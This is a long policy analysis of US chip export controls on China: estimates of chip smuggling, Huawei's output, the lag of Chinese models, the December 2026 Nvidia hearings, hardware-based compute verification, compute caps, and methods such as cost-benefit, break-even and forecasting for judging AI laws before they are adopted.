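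On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200 to China. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls it the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. IFP calculates that Chinese orders for the chip, if filled, would give the country's developers about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in the year. Analysts shouldn't assume that the orders will be delivered, because Beijing blocked the H20. Sellers must certify that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers, but the rule gives no method for checking this.

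Smuggling is harder to measure. Epoch's tally of public allegations comes to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost 90% of the total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

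To estimate the total number of smuggled chips, Epoch had to guess what share of smuggling becomes public. The 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if that share were 80 percent, or 3 million if it were 10 percent. Epoch used a median of about 25 percent and adjusted for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It also made a separate estimate by multiplying the number of sellers on the Chinese side of the trade by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

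The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks because both include some of the same cases. Other estimates aren't fully independent either. The think tank CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that work to estimate a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch used part of CNAS's method.

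Customs records are a better cross-check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025. Smuggling therefore supplied between a fifth and more than half of its computing power. Even the low estimate would be more than enough for a military project, and the high estimate would still leave China far behind the United States.

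Renting chips abroad is generally legal, though some uses and customers are restricted. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. That is an upper limit on what Chinese firms could use, and they surely use much less. But the pool is more than four times China's own stock, so even a modest share of it could offset much of the compute that export controls deny China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a know-your-customer scheme, in which cloud companies check who their clients are, because it can't otherwise see how China uses computing power.

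**Domestic production** of AI chips in China remains small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's leading designer, to make 1.5 million this year, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Epoch estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes this year use foreign memory it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out this year. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Unlike a ban on finished chips, controls on memory and chipmaking equipment therefore affect what China can build for itself.

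About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. The effect of the controls is the difference between China's 10 percent and the share it would have had without them. If that share would have been 20 percent, the controls have cut it by half, but if it would have been 12 percent, they have cut it by only a sixth. Without the controls, American companies might still have outspent Chinese ones, and the Chinese government might still have limited imports to build up its own chip industry.

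### From chips to models, and from models to risk

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. Every model at the top of Epoch's capabilities index in that period was American.

The gap between the US and China looks much smaller when measured by test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June 2026, a record low, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent in October. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the difference between the top models "has closed almost completely". But in late November, Ahmed (2026)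 warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

These findings conflict less than they appear to. Suppose the best American model scores 90 percent on a test and the best Chinese one 80, and a year later they score 98 and 96. The gap has fallen from ten points to two, but the Chinese model may be just as many months behind, because scores bunch together as a test becomes too easy. The lag in months is a better measure for judging export controls, because it shows how long a capability stays out of reach.

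A rough calculation suggests that a shortage of chips should put China about a year behind the United States, which has received about seven times as much computing power. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, and China's supply grows 2.5-fold a year (the rate at which Epoch AI finds worldwide sales growing), China's effective computing power rises 7.5-fold a year. It would then take China about a year to reach the current US level.

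The observed average is seven months. Chinese developers may have made up the difference by renting chips, learning from American models' answers or using their own chips more efficiently. American companies also divide their chips among several rivals and use many of them to serve customers, so the ratio between the largest training runs may be much smaller than seven to one.

There is some direct evidence that scarce chips slow Chinese developers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of a model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers. It also describes how Chinese companies adapted, for example by processing many users' requests together. A shortage can therefore delay a developer now but also lead it to find ways to use fewer chips later.

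The last link, from models to risk, has the least evidence. A seven-month delay could prevent harm if software companies used the leading American model to fix their vulnerabilities before a Chinese developer released the weights of an equally capable one, but it would prevent very little if they waited. Chip controls might also increase some risks. Beijing has denounced the latest proposals as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*), and a government that feels under attack may be less willing to negotiate limits on dangerous AI. Nobody has credibly estimated the size of either effect, so an analyst who claims that export controls reduce catastrophic risk should describe the disaster that a delay of some months would prevent.

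### The Nvidia hearings and the defence bill

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. Senators asked about chip smuggling, sales to Megaspeed and Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Huang as saying, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang had not acknowledged the smuggling before. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

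The admission is more credible because it went against Nvidia's commercial interest, but it doesn't indicate scale and so doesn't narrow Epoch's range. Nvidia's records of where its chips went could be more useful evidence, and Scott said he would demand that the company preserve them. The committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). Lutnick, whose department runs the controls, could tell senators how many H200 licences it has granted.

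The hearing helped get three bills into the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version included all three and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Each bill covers a different way of obtaining computing power.

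The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. Its immediate effect may be small, because the strongest chip that Washington has approved for China is the older H200. The government would still allow H200 sales case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act would mainly stop a president from relaxing the rules further. Further relaxation is a realistic possibility, since President Trump has suggested that he might allow sales of a weakened Blackwell. IFP estimated that this chip would have 12 to 17 times the computing power of an H20.

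The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, such as ASML's machines, and so affects China's domestic chip production. The South Korean newspaper 부산일보 reports in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that foreign companies' existing factories in China would be exempt from the new equipment controls. The exemption protects Samsung and SK but needn't weaken the policy much if those factories don't supply Huawei.

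The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, so that officials could verify whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose software, hardware or periodic visits to the buyer's premises, so the result could be frequent automatic checks on every chip or an occasional warehouse inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the sound practical objection that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced.

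None of the three would stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia, unless legislators have added a rule against this to the final text. The House passed a separate bill on remote access in January.

### What would settle the dispute over chip controls

Supporters and critics of the controls mostly accept that China has far fewer chips, but they disagree about how much this matters and how long it will last. McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Epoch forecasts that Huawei's chips will trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030, which supports the first part of that argument.

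Critics point to the narrowing gap in test scores as evidence that Chinese developers can make up for weak hardware with efficient methods. Some also expect Chinese chipmaking to recover sooner. *Escape Velocity*, by the technology analysis firm Futurum, forecasts that China's AI chips will overcome their constraints in 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips grew almost 14-fold between late 2023 and late 2025. But revenue is a poor guide to computing power, because a company with captive customers can sell weak chips at high prices. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones encourage evasion.

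Some of these disagreements should become testable in the next two years.

| What to watch | Expected if chips are the main limit | Expected if China can work around the controls |
|---|---|---|
| **The gap between models, in months** | It widens as American companies install newer chips | It stays near seven months or shrinks |
| **Chinese models after large H200 deliveries** | They catch up noticeably within a year or so | They improve at about the same rate as before |
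| **Huawei's output in 2028** | Around 1 percent of Nvidia's | Well above 11 percent |
| **The price of smuggled Nvidia chips in China** | It stays well above the normal price | It falls towards the normal price as buyers switch |

The 11 percent is Epoch's estimate of what Huawei could reach in 2028 if it smuggled ten times as much usable memory as China produced for it. A higher figure would mean the forecast was badly wrong. Epoch also reports that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Buyers wouldn't pay so much if Huawei's chips were a good substitute, so for now this evidence favours the supporters.

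Chinese models could improve for reasons other than access to H200s, so the H200 test would be more convincing if the companies that received the chips pulled ahead of Chinese rivals that did not. Even a clear result would show only how chip controls affect the American lead. A finding that they lengthen it from seven months to 12 wouldn't show that they had kept chips from the Chinese army.

### Verification built into hardware

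A location check works because signals can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur can't be in China. Ansari cites research estimating that such a system, with a few dozen servers, would cost less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already contains secure components that could run the check.

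Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, covers 20 mechanisms and sorts them by readiness. The table gives the main ones.

| Readiness | Mechanisms | What they could establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Usable now** | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, visits to data centres | That a large cluster exists and roughly how heavily its owner uses it |
| **Needs engineering but no new science** | Location checks by software, a register of chips, identity checks on cloud customers | Where chips are and who is using them |
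| **Needs research** | Tamper-resistant counters on chips, mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model, off-switches in hardware | How much computing went into a model, and whether the developer kept to a limit |
| **Speculative** | Training that can start only when several governments approve it by digital signature | Joint control of large training runs |

Some of the technology for monitoring training compute exists, but not in the form a regulator would need. The H100 counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, not to provide evidence to an inspector who distrusts the chip's operator. Its secure mode can verify what one processor is doing, but not what thousands are doing together in frontier training. Software can recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the customer cooperates,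 but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who don't. The more ambitious counters have no working prototype.

Location checks would help most with enforcing export controls. They might have revealed early whether Megaspeed's missing 50,000 processors had left Malaysia. But they wouldn't show who was using a chip remotely, or whether its owner had trained a dangerous model on it.

International treaty proposals need much more. Ansari describes two, a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" with limits that chips themselves would enforce. Both assume counters, proofs or off-switches that two rival governments would trust. Ansari rates the mechanisms most useful for a treaty as mostly the least mature, except for physical inspections and controls on chip factories.

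Developing the counters would take leading chip companies 18 months to four years, and getting enough of the new chips into use would take about four more years. If work began now, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects governments' leverage over chip production to weaken between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and developers learn to train models across scattered sites. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further along, but the conclusion that treaty verification is years away doesn't depend on any single rating.

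No device will be fully secure against a state that has it in its own laboratory. Ansari therefore proposes the standard that nuclear inspectors use, which requires tampering to leave evidence that someone can find later. Politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. An off-switch would give the US government power over every country that imports the chips if it controlled the switch alone, and few governments would accept that. Sharing control among several states might help, but nobody has designed a way to do this in detail.

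### What would make a cap on training compute bind

A cap on training compute has an effect only if it is lower than what developers would otherwise use. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a cap at that level would not have stopped those models. To stop models from becoming more capable, a government would have to set the cap below what developers currently use and keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

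A lower cap on training compute is harder to enforce because a developer can exceed it with fewer chips. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent of its peak would need 2.9 million days to complete 10^26 operations, so a developer could finish in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. With their cooling, these might draw 40 megawatts, which an electricity company would certainly notice. To enforce a cap of 10^25 operations, inspectors would have to find clusters of about 2,900 chips. If training efficiency triples every year, regulators would have to lower that cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to hold capability constant, and a developer could then exceed it in 100 days with just over 320 chips.

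The rule would also have to define which computing counts towards the total. It would have to include reinforcement learning and the computing behind any larger model used for distillation, or developers would shift their work to whichever was left out. The SAFE Act draft leaves these definitions to CAISI.

Someone independent must also be able to check the count. Ansari notes that the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures. That may be tolerable when the figure determines who must publish a document, but a cap could deprive a company of its most valuable product, so developers would be much more tempted to undercount. Until chips have trustworthy counters, a national regulator would have to combine cloud companies' records, electricity data, inspections and reports from employees. It would also need the power to stop a run in progress,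 because a fine imposed after training would leave the company with the model.

A cap binds only the developers it covers. If the United States alone imposed one with Chinese developers still seven months behind, those developers would reach the capped level about seven months later and could then go past it. Tighter chip controls might lengthen that delay but couldn't make it permanent. A cap that both countries observed would need the verification that Ansari expects to take six to eight years or more.

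## Estimating a policy's effects before it is adopted

Legislators have to vote on an audit law or a chip control before anyone can observe its effects. Economists, forecasters and policy researchers have tried several ways of estimating those effects in advance. Most of these methods require knowing how much a safety measure reduces the risk of a catastrophe when companies carry it out, which nobody has measured.

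### Cost-benefit analysis

Since the early 1980s the White House has required federal agencies to do a formal cost-benefit analysis of most economically significant regulations, according to Leiserson's *Reforming regulation*. The agency describes the problem and the baseline, lists the alternatives (including doing nothing), and estimates the costs and benefits of each in dollars. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews the result. Under a 1993 executive order, the agency should choose the option with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires something else. Dudley (2025), who once ran OIRA, emphasises in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that the analysis informs the decision but does not determine it.

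The agency adds up the net benefits of each year, giving later years less weight:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)^t

where NPV is the net present value, Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, and r is the discount rate.

Agencies include deaths in this sum by using the value of a statistical life, about $10 million, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, an epidemic that killed 100,000 Americans would cause a loss of $1 trillion, before counting illness or lost work.

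The requirement applies to agencies, not to legislatures. Congress could pass the MONITOR Act without such an analysis, and the Commerce Department would need one only when it wrote major rules to carry out the act.

Agencies now follow the 2003 version of instructions called Circular A-4. The budget office issued a replacement in November 2023, which covered proposed rules from March 2024, but rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The two versions differ most visibly in their discount rates. Under the 2003 version, agencies must use both 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version started at 2 percent and used lower rates for the distant future. The table shows what preventing a $1 trillion loss that would otherwise be certain is worth today at three constant rates.

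| When the loss would occur | At 7 percent | At 3 percent | At 2 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In 10 years** | $508 billion | $744 billion | $820 billion |
| **In 100 years** | $1.2 billion | $52 billion | $138 billion |

The choice of discount rate changes the present value of a loss by a factor of about 120 if the loss is a century away, but by a factor of only 1.6 if it is ten years away. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe expect it within a decade or two, so the return to the 2003 circular weakens the case for an AI rule much less than the case for a climate rule.

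LawAI recommended a discount rate of zero for irreversible harms when it commented on the 2023 draft. Discounting assumes that a resource is worth more today because people can invest it, but nobody can invest something that has been lost for good. LawAI also praised the British government's method, which adds the yearly chance of a devastating catastrophe to the discount rate. But an agency using that method would discount future benefits more heavily as the danger grew, which makes little sense for a rule meant to reduce the danger.

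### Why rare catastrophes fit badly

Agencies, like insurers, have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability. They have to rely on judgement, and a small change in the estimate can reverse the result of their analysis. Assumptions matter a great deal even where data are plentiful. Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026) reports that correcting the Environmental Protection Agency's assumptions and accounting errors turned its projected net benefits from scrapping the standards into a net loss of $670 billion.

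Analysts may also leave out a benefit they can't value. Leiserson gives an example from tax policy. In 2024 the Treasury announced measures against a tax avoidance strategy and expected them to raise more than $100 billion over a decade. When the Trump administration later moved to reverse one of them, the only economic effect it identified was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. Cost-benefit analysis conventionally treats tax payments as transfers that cancel out, so the total left out what the measure was meant to achieve. The total for an AI rule would similarly leave out its main benefit if the agency put a dollar figure on the paperwork but described the prevented catastrophe only in words.

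Extinction is a further problem because adding up the value of everyone alive leaves out the people who would have lived later. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, accepts that such problems need attention but thinks the government's procedures are a bigger obstacle. OIRA reviews the rules that agencies propose, so if the Commerce Department never proposes a rule on dangerous models, nobody has to compare the costs and benefits of that choice.

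Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks to find worthwhile measures that agencies have neglected. OIRA set a precedent during George W. Bush's presidency, when it sent agencies "prompt letters" about useful rules they were not pursuing. Such a review could put AI on an agency's agenda, but the agency would still have to estimate how much its rule would reduce the risk.

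### What compliance costs

Official cost estimates for AI rules are rough, even though costs look easier to estimate than benefits. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an analysis for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) examined California privacy rules that require some businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data. Economists working for the state estimated that the assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year, which would cost $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. The total came to between $89 million and $354 million, depending on whether the rules affected a quarter or all of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law.

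Rinehart points out that many small businesses would hire consultants, at around $148 an hour, which would raise the cost to $17,760 each. He also tried an unusual check on the official figures by asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. He asked about the risk assessments, California's rules on automated decisions, and a proposed Biden administration rule that would have made developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

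| Hours per company in the first year | Official estimate | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California risk assessments** | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| **California rules on automated decisions** | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| **Proposed federal reporting rule** | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that agencies may systematically underestimate the burden. His results support this better for later years than for the first year, when ChatGPT's estimates overlap with the official ones or fall below them. The agreement among the three models is weak evidence because they may all have learned from the same trade association complaints. Rinehart also did not compare their answers with hours that companies had recorded, and he describes all the estimates as "heroic". A 2018 Government Accountability Office review, which he cites, found that official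 estimates erred in both directions. One paperwork estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart's ten-year totals appear to contain an arithmetic error. The official estimate for the risk assessments is $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or about $765 million over ten years before discounting. Rinehart reports up to $7 billion, the figure one gets by adding up ten years of costs and then counting that total again for every year. Correcting this error reduces his highest language-model estimate for these assessments from $74 billion to about $7.5 billion.

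For rules that cover only frontier developers, this dispute hardly matters. The federal reporting rule would have applied to at most 15 companies. Even if each spent Claude's figure of 1,140 hours at a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, the total would be $1.7 million in the first year. A safety rule costs much more if it delays a product, and an estimate of paperwork costs doesn't include delay.

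### Break-even analysis

An agency that can't estimate a benefit can still work out how large the benefit would have to be. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on an environmental law blog, describes this break-even approach as a possible aid to officials who must weigh benefits without a price. If a rule costs C a year and could prevent a loss of L, it pays for itself when

Δp ≥ C ÷ L

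where Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of the loss. A rule that costs $200 million a year and might prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe has to cut the yearly probability by 0.02 percentage points, which means preventing one such catastrophe every 5,000 years on average.

Whether 0.02 percentage points is a lot depends on the risk without the rule. If that risk is 1 percent a year, the rule has to remove a fiftieth of it, and if it is 0.1 percent, a fifth. At 0.01 percent, even a rule that removed all the risk would cost more than it was worth.

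The answer changes sharply if the rule also delays benefits. If D is the yearly value of what people lose through delay, the condition becomes

Δp ≥ (C + D) ÷ L

Suppose a licensing law delays every new model by a month, and each year's new models are worth $120 billion a year more to users and companies than the old ones (an invented figure). The delay costs $10 billion, so the law now has to cut the yearly probability by 1.02 percentage points, 51 times as much as before. If regulators held back only a tenth of the models, by value, the delay would cost $1 billion and the law would have to cut the probability by 0.12 points. A licensing regulator's speed and selectivity can therefore matter more than its budget.

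As with chip controls, the delay itself reduces the risk only if someone uses the extra time, for example to repair vulnerable software.

Break-even analysis becomes much less useful when the potential loss, L, is enormous. A $200 million rule against a $100 trillion catastrophe breaks even if it reduces the probability of the catastrophe by just two in a million a year. No evidence could show whether a rule achieves that, and a badly designed rule could easily increase the risk by as much.

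### How much Jones's calculation would justify spending

The economist Charles Jones approaches the same problem from the other end and calculates how much it would be worth paying to avoid the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, starts with the $10 million value of a life. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing each person, avoiding that risk is worth

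0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones reckons that spending 5 percent of GDP a year on reducing it could be justified. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the calculation depends heavily on how much of the risk the spending removes. With GDP per person at $90,000 and no growth or discounting, spending 5 percent of GDP for 20 years costs $90,000 per person and is worthwhile only if it removes at least 90 percent of the risk. Spending 1 percent over the same period costs $18,000 and must remove at least 18 percent.

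Jones also built a fuller model that accounts for how effective the spending is. In most of the scenarios he considered, it justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $300 billion for the United States, even if future generations are given no value. This is a strong reason to look for ways of reducing the risk, but the model doesn't identify a programme that could use $300 billion effectively and cut the risk by a fifth.

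Jones's figures make cheap laws look attractive. By those figures, removing a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. A law costing $200 million a year would cost $4 billion over 20 years, so it would have to remove only about 0.01 percent of that risk to justify its cost. Someone who accepts the 1 percent figure should worry more about whether such a law reduces the risk at all than about what it costs.

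### Multiplying along the chain

An analyst can estimate a bill's effect by putting a number on each step of its mechanism and multiplying:

E = P × V × K × R

P is the probability that the bill passes, V is the share of the risk that comes from models it covers, K is the share of that covered risk that comes from developers who comply only because of the bill, and R is the fraction by which compliance reduces the risk from those developers' models. The table applies these factors to an imaginary audit bill. The last column shows how the result changes when one factor moves from its low value to its high value and the others stay at their central values.

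| Factor | Low | Central | High | Share of total risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passage** | 20% | 30% | 40% | 0.84% to 1.68% |
| **Coverage** | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.90% to 1.62% |
| **Compliance** | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0.84% to 1.68% |
| **Risk reduction given compliance** | 1% | 10% | 40% | 0.13% to 5.04% |

With the central values, the bill removes about 1.3 percent of the risk. With every factor at its low value it removes 0.04 percent, and with every factor at its high value it removes 11.5 percent, which is 288 times as much. Most of that range comes from the last factor. Knowing that factor exactly would reduce the ratio between the high and low estimates to about seven, while knowing the other three exactly would reduce it only to 40. Research on whether audits catch dangerous models would therefore improve this estimate far more than another count of Senate votes.

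The chance of passage matters to a campaigner deciding which bill to support, but it shouldn't affect how a legislator votes, because the costs also arise only if the bill passes. If it passes, the bill removes 4.2 percent of the risk in the central estimate. If the risk is a 1 percent yearly chance of losing $1 trillion, that reduction is worth $420 million a year, about twice the cost of a $200 million law. The low values give $20 million a year and the high values give $2.9 billion.

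Multiplying the factors can give the wrong answer if they are related. Suppose 60 percent of developers comply, but those that refuse have the most dangerous models, so the compliant ones account for only 30 percent of the covered risk. An analyst who used the 60 percent would estimate twice the bill's actual effect. A bill's chance of passing and the amount it would reduce risk may also be related, since legislators often weaken a bill to get it through.

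Using typical values can also understate the average effect. If risk reductions of 1, 10 and 40 percent are equally likely, the middle value is 10 percent but the average is 17. The chain also covers only one route from a policy to its effects. California might copy a federal bill that fails, and a bill that passes might push dangerous work to companies it doesn't cover. An analyst who considers either effect likely should estimate it separately and add it to or subtract it from the total.

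### Asking experts

Researchers have no measurements of the last factor, so they have turned to expert opinion. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues took 27 safety measures from the literature and asked 76 experts how effective and technically feasible they were, and which combinations they preferred. The experts' fields included AI safety, weapons of mass destruction, critical infrastructure, democracy and discrimination.

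Three measures had the most support among the experts: reporting incidents and sharing security information, having third parties audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that these were effective in each of four risk areas, and more than 40 percent included them in their preferred combinations of measures.

This is useful evidence about which measures deserve attention, but it isn't enough to fill in the last row of the table. Sixty percent of experts might agree that audits reduce a risk but think they reduce it by only a hundredth. The experts were also judging safety measures, not laws. Even if a good audit is very effective, a law that lets developers choose a lenient auditor may achieve little.

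*Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. It fell back to 0.4 percent if governments also required companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers protected their models against misuse.

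That is a reduction of 1.1 percentage points. For a $1 trillion loss, it would be worth $11 billion a year, which is 55 times the cost of a $200 million rule but barely enough to justify the hypothetical licensing law and its month of delay. An AI law could account for only part of the reduction, because screening DNA orders is a separate policy. The estimate is still only the opinion of a small panel, but it can be used in a break-even calculation, and other researchers can challenge it.

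The same panel misjudged how quickly AI would improve. Most of its experts expected models to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but testing suggested that an OpenAI model had done so by the spring of 2025. Benjamin Todd found a similar pattern when he scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people chosen for their records of accurate prediction) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

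Someone who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably also expect dangerous abilities to arrive later than they do and a compute threshold to stay useful for longer than it does. Correcting these errors doesn't always strengthen the case for stricter rules, because faster progress also increases what people lose when a regulator delays a model. A good record of predicting test scores is limited evidence that someone can predict what a law will do. Forecasters can check their predictions of test scores within months, but they can't observe whether a law prevented a catastrophe.

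### Why a conditional forecast is not an effect

Forecasters can estimate the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and the chance if it fails. Even when both forecasts are perfect, the difference between them can be a wrong estimate of the law's effect, because legislators are more likely to act after a frightening incident, when the danger is already high.

Suppose the coming year is equally likely to be alarming or calm.

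| | Chance that the law passes | Risk without the law | Risk with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarming year** | 80% | 4% | 3% |
| **Calm year** | 20% | 1% | 0.75% |

The law cuts the risk by a quarter in both alarming and calm years. But if it passes, the year is probably an alarming one, so the correct forecast is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 2.55 percent. If it fails, the year is probably calm, and the forecast is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 percent. Someone who compared the two forecasts would wrongly conclude that the law raises the risk by more than half.

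If the mix of years is the same with and without the law, the law cuts the risk from 2.5 percent to 1.875 percent. Statisticians write the forecast of 2.55 percent as P(harm | law) and the 1.875 percent as P(harm | do(law)), where "do" means that someone imposes the law without anything else having changed first.

The error can also make a law look more effective than it is. A competent government might be more likely both to pass the law and to take other useful precautions, and a simple comparison would count the effects of those precautions as effects of the law. The biological risk panel avoided part of this problem by asking about safeguards in a world where AI had already reached a fixed level of ability. Its members might still have imagined that a government willing to require DNA screening would be better prepared in other ways.

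Researchers can reduce the problem by asking forecasters to compare a world where the Senate passes a bill by one vote with a world where it rejects the same bill by one vote. The two worlds should be almost identical up to the vote, so forecasters would not be comparing an alarming year with a calm one. They would still have to guess what the law would do.

### Scoring a policy's design

Other researchers grade the text of a policy without trying to predict its results. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scores AI policies on five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, competition, and industrial policy. They interviewed 24 experts and used 91 model policies to develop 31 weighted criteria. In the safety score, for instance, testing and evaluation count for 25 percent and whistleblower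 protection for 10 percent.

The tool divides a policy into overlapping 200-word passages. A language model converts each passage and each criterion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool measures how similar each passage's list is to each criterion's list and keeps the best match for each criterion. Carvão and colleagues then tried the method on 883 documents from the AGORA archive and found, as they had with the model policies, that most policies serve several goals.

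A score of this kind measures which topics a policy covers. Carvão and colleagues state that the tool can't distinguish between provisions that promote, restrict or exempt something. A clause that excuses developers from testing could therefore score about as well as one that requires testing, and a bill that blocked state safety laws might score well on safety because it covered them at length. The scores also separate the goals poorly. The 20 policies chosen as models of safety averaged 53.3 out of 100 on safety and 54.7 on national security. Carvão and colleagues regard the overlap as a real feature of AI policy, but some of it occurs because both sets of criteria include cybersecurity.

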